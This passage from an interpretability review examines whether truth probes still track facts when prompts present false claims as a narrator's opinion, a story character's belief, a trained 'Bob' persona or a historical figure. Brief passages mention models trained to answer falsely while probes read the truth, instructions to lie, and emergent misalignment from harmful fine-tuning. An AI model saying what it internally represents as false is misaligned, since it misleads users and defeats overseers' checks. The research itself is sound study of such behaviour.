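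They tested the template on two kinds of false passage. For general questions, they replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type, as Longpre and colleagues did. For questions about how two people or organizations are related, they inserted the two names into a text that describes a different relation. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without a passage, and measured how often it still gave its original answer:

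memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of responses that contain the original answer, and p_s is the share that contain the substitute. A model that always follows the passage scores 0. The table gives the ratio in percent for text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, and Llama-2-7B-chat, both prompted without worked examples.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, general | Llama 2, general | GPT-3.5, relations | Llama 2, relations |
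|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question | 35.2 | 44.6 | 22.5 | 81.6 |
| With "based on the given text" | 16.6 | 26.4 | 24.6 | 83.5 |
| With an instruction to use the text | 17.7 | 20.2 | 17.1 | 75.1 |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 75.4 |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction | 9.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 72.8 |

On general questions, the opinion prompt did better than either way of pointing to the text. One passage named Bosco as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl, in place of Lady Gaga. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" until the prompt asked for Bob's opinion. (The passage still mentioned her album *Joanne*, the kind of leftover clue that makes name swaps an imperfect test.)

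But much of the improvement occurs even without presenting the passage as Bob's opinion. Adding "based on the given text" lowered GPT-3.5's ratio by 18.6 points, and the opinion prompt lowered it by only 5.6 points more. On relations, an instruction did slightly better than the opinion prompt in both models. Zhou and colleagues also report a fall from 35.2% to 3.0%, but they got it with a prompt that combined Bob's opinion with an instruction and up to 16 worked examples containing false passages. The worked examples alone lowered the ratio to 7.0%.

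These models are old, and the gains may be smaller on current ones, since Jeripity Venkata found that three newer models already follow a false sentence almost every time without any instruction. Researchers still treat the method as standard. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) includes it in its comparison, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) cites it as a way to make models follow a passage.

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested an opinion prompt on GPT-4o in *Know Or Not*. They asked questions about government policy in Singapore after removing the answer from the supplied material, and counted how often the model declined to answer. When a search supplied five related entries, the model declined 38.4% of the time with the opinion prompt, 40.2% with a basic prompt that asked it to cite sources and report missing information, and 60.7% with a strict instruction to use only the material.

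In a similar test by Zhou and colleagues, the opinion prompt had raised GPT-3.5's rate of correctly saying "I don't know" from 30.6% to 83.3%. The results aren't directly comparable, because the basic prompt for GPT-4o already included an instruction to report missing information. Still, they suggest that a direct instruction can now help more than an opinion prompt when the answer is missing. They don't show what happens when a passage contradicts GPT-4o's world knowledge.

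### What an opinion prompt might change inside the model

"Bob thinks Paris is in England" can be true while "Paris is in England" is false. Distinguishing these claims can help a model predict text, since the next sentence might correct Bob. Presenting a passage as someone's opinion might therefore lead a model to answer from the passage without moving the passage's claim to the true side of a truth direction.

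A frozen world-truth probe should score "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in England" by a wider margin when a passage attributes the claim that Paris is in England to Bob than when it states the claim as fact. This prediction still needs testing, because Zhou and colleagues measured only answers.

The researcher should use the probe to score the plain statement "Paris is in England", placed after the passage and the instruction, rather than the answer "England" to the question "Where is Paris in Bob's opinion?" "England" is the true answer to that question, so a high score for it would not be an error.

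The opinion template also changes two things together, because it puts the passage in quotation marks and changes the question. A better experiment would vary them separately:

| | Asks where Paris is | Asks where Bob thinks Paris is |
|---|---|---|
| Passage states the claim as fact | ordinary conflict prompt | changes only the question |
| Passage quotes Bob | changes only the passage | opinion-based prompt |

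If the quotation protects the truth reading, the margin should be wider in both cells of the bottom row. (The top-right cell needs some mention of Bob, for example as the author of the passage.)

The prediction could fail even if the model represents Bob's claim as false. Schouten and colleagues' results with picture descriptions suggest that a probe can respond to the mention of a claim whether or not the text endorses it, so a quotation might raise the probe's score for "Paris is in England".

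### A character's belief and the facts of a story

There is some evidence that a model can represent a person's belief separately from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories in which something changes. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers then added a statement about the pitcher, which gives four cases:

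| Statement | Noor sees the swap | True in the story | True according to Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes | yes |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no | no |
| The pitcher contains almond milk | no | yes | no |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no | yes |

Every combination of the two labels occurs, so a probe for one can't succeed by reading the other.

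Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token. The best probe for the actual state was 97.8% accurate and the best for the character's belief was 78.3% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. On most heads, probes for the character's belief did no better than chance. A probe that had to distinguish all four cases was 79.0% accurate, where guessing would give 25%.

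The belief result is weaker than the other two, but a simple shortcut doesn't seem to explain it. A linear probe that combined the pitcher's contents with whether Noor saw the swap could get three of the four cases right, for an accuracy of 75%. It would be perfect on one version of the story and at chance on the other, but the best head's accuracy was 80.7% when the character's belief was true and 76.2% when it was false.

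A shortcut could also explain the 97.8%. The swap happens in both versions, so the true statement always describes the pitcher's later state. A probe could detect which state came last without picking up anything more general about truth.

To find out whether the model uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of selected heads along the probes' directions and asked the model what the character believed. Without a push, Mistral was right in 95% of stories where the character saw the change but only 33% of stories where the character missed it. When the character missed it, the model usually reported the actual state instead of the mistaken belief. Pushing along the direction for the character's belief made almost no difference. Pushing along a direction for "true for the character and false in the story" raised accuracy on mistaken beliefs to 66% but lowered accuracy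 on correct beliefs to 85%.

In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy on mistaken beliefs from 47% to 74% and lowered accuracy on correct ones from 73% to 63%. The share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The push may have mostly made the model favour one kind of answer instead of improving how well it tracked who believes what.

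The "actual state" in these stories also comes from the text. Mistral's training doesn't determine what Noor's pitcher contains, so the experiment separates a story's claim from a character's view of it. With an opinion prompt about Paris, the model would have to separate Bob's view from something it learned in training.

### Questions about what Bob thinks

Mallen and colleagues come closer to this case with models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. Some of the prompts ask for an opinion, as in "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?". The models learned to answer yes for Bob when a city is east of Greenwich, so they wrongly answer yes for Sydney.

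For probes trained on Alice's prompts and applied to Bob's, the researchers measured how much of the possible loss in AUROC each probe avoided:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling and the floor are both AUROCs for predicting the truth. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in his own prompts. A result of 1 means that the probe predicts the truth in Bob's prompts as well as the ceiling probe does in Alice's.

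Averaged over 96 fine-tuned models, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. On the hemisphere questions, it recovered 92% in this harder test. The method reads the activation at the answer, where a probe could easily have followed Bob's answer instead of the truth.

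A model can give Bob's false answer while a probe still indicates the true one, even when the question asks what Bob thinks. This result held most reliably in the middle layers. In later layers, the probe results sometimes matched the model's output instead, much as Campbell and colleagues found with instructions to lie.

These models also learned Bob's errors through training rather than from a passage, and they had to answer correctly for Alice, which favored keeping the truth available. For most of the models, training changed only a small part of the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best methods recovered 69% on the harder test, compared with 76% for the same set of models under the lighter training.

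The science task's prompts include a supporting passage, and Bob accepts any answer that appears in it. On this task, the method that did best overall recovered only 40% of the gap. That percentage is hard to interpret because the models didn't behave very differently for Bob and Alice, but it is still a reason not to assume that the hemisphere result extends to passages.

### Probes that find the opinion

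Even when a model represents both an opinion and the right answer, a researcher's probe can detect the opinion instead. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* shows how this happens with contrast-consistent search. Passage truth can satisfy the method's two terms as well as world truth does, and the paper proves that any other yes-or-no property of a question can too, such as whether Alice thinks the answer is yes. Both terms are zero if the probe sets p(x⁺) to 1 and p(x⁻) to 0 when she thinks so, and the reverse when she doesn't. Which property the method finds depends on how prominent each one is in the activations.

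To test this, the researchers gave Google DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Before the model's answer, they randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that don't use labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment.

The activations still contained the correct sentiment. A plot of them showed two large groups that matched Alice's opinion, with smaller groups inside them that matched the review's sentiment. Logistic regression trained on correct labels still worked well.

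As the researchers point out, these probes could be detecting whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than detecting her opinion. The methods also detected "Banana" and "Shed" when the researchers added one of those words at random to each prompt. The prompt also described Alice as an expert and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

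Another experiment avoided the matching words. In worked examples, Alice identified the topic of each text correctly unless it was about a company. She answered those wrongly because she disliked capitalism. She stated no view on the final text. Almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search still predicted her wrong answer for companies, though the runs differed only in their random starting weights. The two other methods usually found the right topic.

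This suggests that the result for a prompt quoting Bob's opinion about Paris could depend on how the probe is found. A direction found without labels on such prompts may track Bob's opinion, even if a probe trained with labels could still recover where Paris is.

### Historical personas

A persona prompt goes further than a quotation because the model has to speak as the person instead of reporting the person's views. Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they compared falsehoods the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with falsehoods on similar topics the person would have rejected.

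They induced the personas in four ways:

- **System prompt.** A description of the character, the era, the style of speech and the limits of the person's knowledge.
- **Examples.** Up to 32 questions with first-person answers about the person's life, which never give the name.
- **Persona training.** Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, used with the system prompt.
- **Character training.** A longer process that trains the model on a written account of the character's worldview and on reflections written as the character.

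Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in 100% of tests with the system prompt, 98.4% after persona training, and 50.4% with the examples.

#### A small lift and a large gap

Sturgeon and colleagues report two results that seem to conflict. After persona training, falsehoods that the person would have believed scored only 0.05 higher on the calibrated scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the person would have accepted. Yet the gap between falsehoods the person would have believed and those the person would have rejected grew by 0.93.

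The two results measure different changes in different units. The lift follows the believed falsehoods alone, on the calibrated scale and with a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model. The gap uses raw scores from the original probe and compares two changes:

gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

It can therefore be large when no score has risen. The table shows the raw changes at layer 30 of Llama:

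| Method | Believed falsehoods | Rejected falsehoods | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | −0.91 | −1.88 | 0.97 |
| 32 examples | −0.50 | −1.38 | 0.88 |
| Persona training | −0.07 | −1.67 | 1.60 |

All the scores fell, including those of true statements, but they fell least for falsehoods that the person would have believed. The persona limited the drop for these statements more than it moved them towards the true side.

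Layer 30 shows how the gap arises but is a poor place to measure its size, because in a separate check the original probe couldn't separate true from false statements in chat format between layers 24 and 30. At layer 56, where it could, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for the examples, 0.93 for persona training and 0.56 for character training.

Some of the gap may also have little to do with the particular persona. When the researchers replaced the 32 examples with neutral encyclopedia facts, they still found a gap of about 0.35 in Llama at layer 30. Examples about other historical people gave a gap of 0.67, and examples about the right person gave 0.88. The controls therefore reproduced a good part of the effect in Llama, although the paper's main text says they did not reproduce it. In Qwen 3 8B, the controls gave no positive gap.

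#### Why the researchers call role-play shallow

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts, examples and persona training mostly change what the model says. They base this partly on two results. Falsehoods the portrayed person would have believed stayed below the midpoint between false and true, and none of the three methods significantly lowered the scores of truths the person would have rejected, relative to truths the person would have accepted. Both results should have been different if the model had adopted Darwin's worldview.

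The model's behaviour fits this. After persona training, the researchers had the model assert one of the persona's false beliefs, then replied that many experts disagree. The model maintained the claim only 14.2% of the time, and often retracted it while staying in character. When they asked a question that depended on the claim, the model reasoned from it 34.5% of the time.

Deeper training had larger effects. After character training, Llama defended such claims 62.3% of the time, and a retrained probe scored both believed falsehoods and rejected truths differently. The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful answers, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. The probe can therefore detect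 larger changes, so the small change under role-play isn't simply due to an insensitive probe.

The researchers also trained a probe to separate falsehoods a persona believes from those it rejects, and found a cosine of −0.003 between its direction and the truth direction. They take this as evidence that the model represents a persona's endorsement separately from truth. The cosine alone is weak evidence, since probes at nearly right angles can still transfer well. Without a persona, the truth probe gave both groups of falsehoods similar scores (−1.10 and −0.97), which is more direct evidence.

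The persona did affect the probe, despite the label "shallow". A gap appeared for all 15 personas with the system prompt, so a short description was enough to change how the probe scored one falsehood relative to another. The averages don't show how often an individual believed falsehood scored above an individual truth.

#### Who makes the statement

The researchers put each statement in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. The model was playing Darwin, but the statement came from the user, so the results show how the model represents a statement made to the character. It may represent the character's own statements differently.

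Sturgeon and colleagues write that placing statements in the model's turn didn't significantly change their results, but the appendix they cite covers a different check, on retrained probes. The placement could matter a great deal. Lampinen and colleagues studied long conversations in which they applied a probe to answers in the model's own turn, after the model had apparently made similar claims, and the scores reversed.

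### How the frames compare

The experiments differ in what counts as the true answer, so "readable" doesn't mean the same thing in every row:

| Frame | Source | Whether the true answer stays readable | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrator's opinion | Zhou and colleagues | unknown | measures only answers |
| A story character's false belief | Zhu and colleagues | yes, for the facts of the story | no conflict with parametric knowledge |
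| An expert's stated opinion | *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* | yes with labelled probes, but other methods find the opinion | the true answer is in the text |
| A named character with trained errors | Mallen and colleagues | mostly, in the middle layers | the models trained on both sets of answers |
| A historical persona | Sturgeon and colleagues | mostly, judging by average scores | the user makes the statement |

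Three of the rows concern somebody else's view, and in each a suitable probe could still read the right answer. That supports the prediction about Bob, but none of them combines a false passage with a fact the model learned in training. Openly fictional stories changed probe scores much less than role-play conversations did. One probe, trained on wrong answers the model was told to give, was mostly unaffected by personas that deny known facts.

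The effect may depend on who asserts the claim. A quotation attributes the claim to Bob, a passage presents it as fact, and in a role-play conversation the model asserts it. If so, a probe's margin for "Paris is in France" should be widest after the quotation and narrowest after the role-play conversation.

A researcher could test this by putting the same false sentence in all three places, following it with the same plain statements, and applying the same frozen probe. The prompts would need to match in length and in how often they repeat the claim, because the role-play conversations that reversed the scores were also long and repetitive. If the margins were then equal, repetition would be a better explanation than the speaker, and presenting a passage as Bob's opinion would do little to stop it from changing the probe's truth scores.
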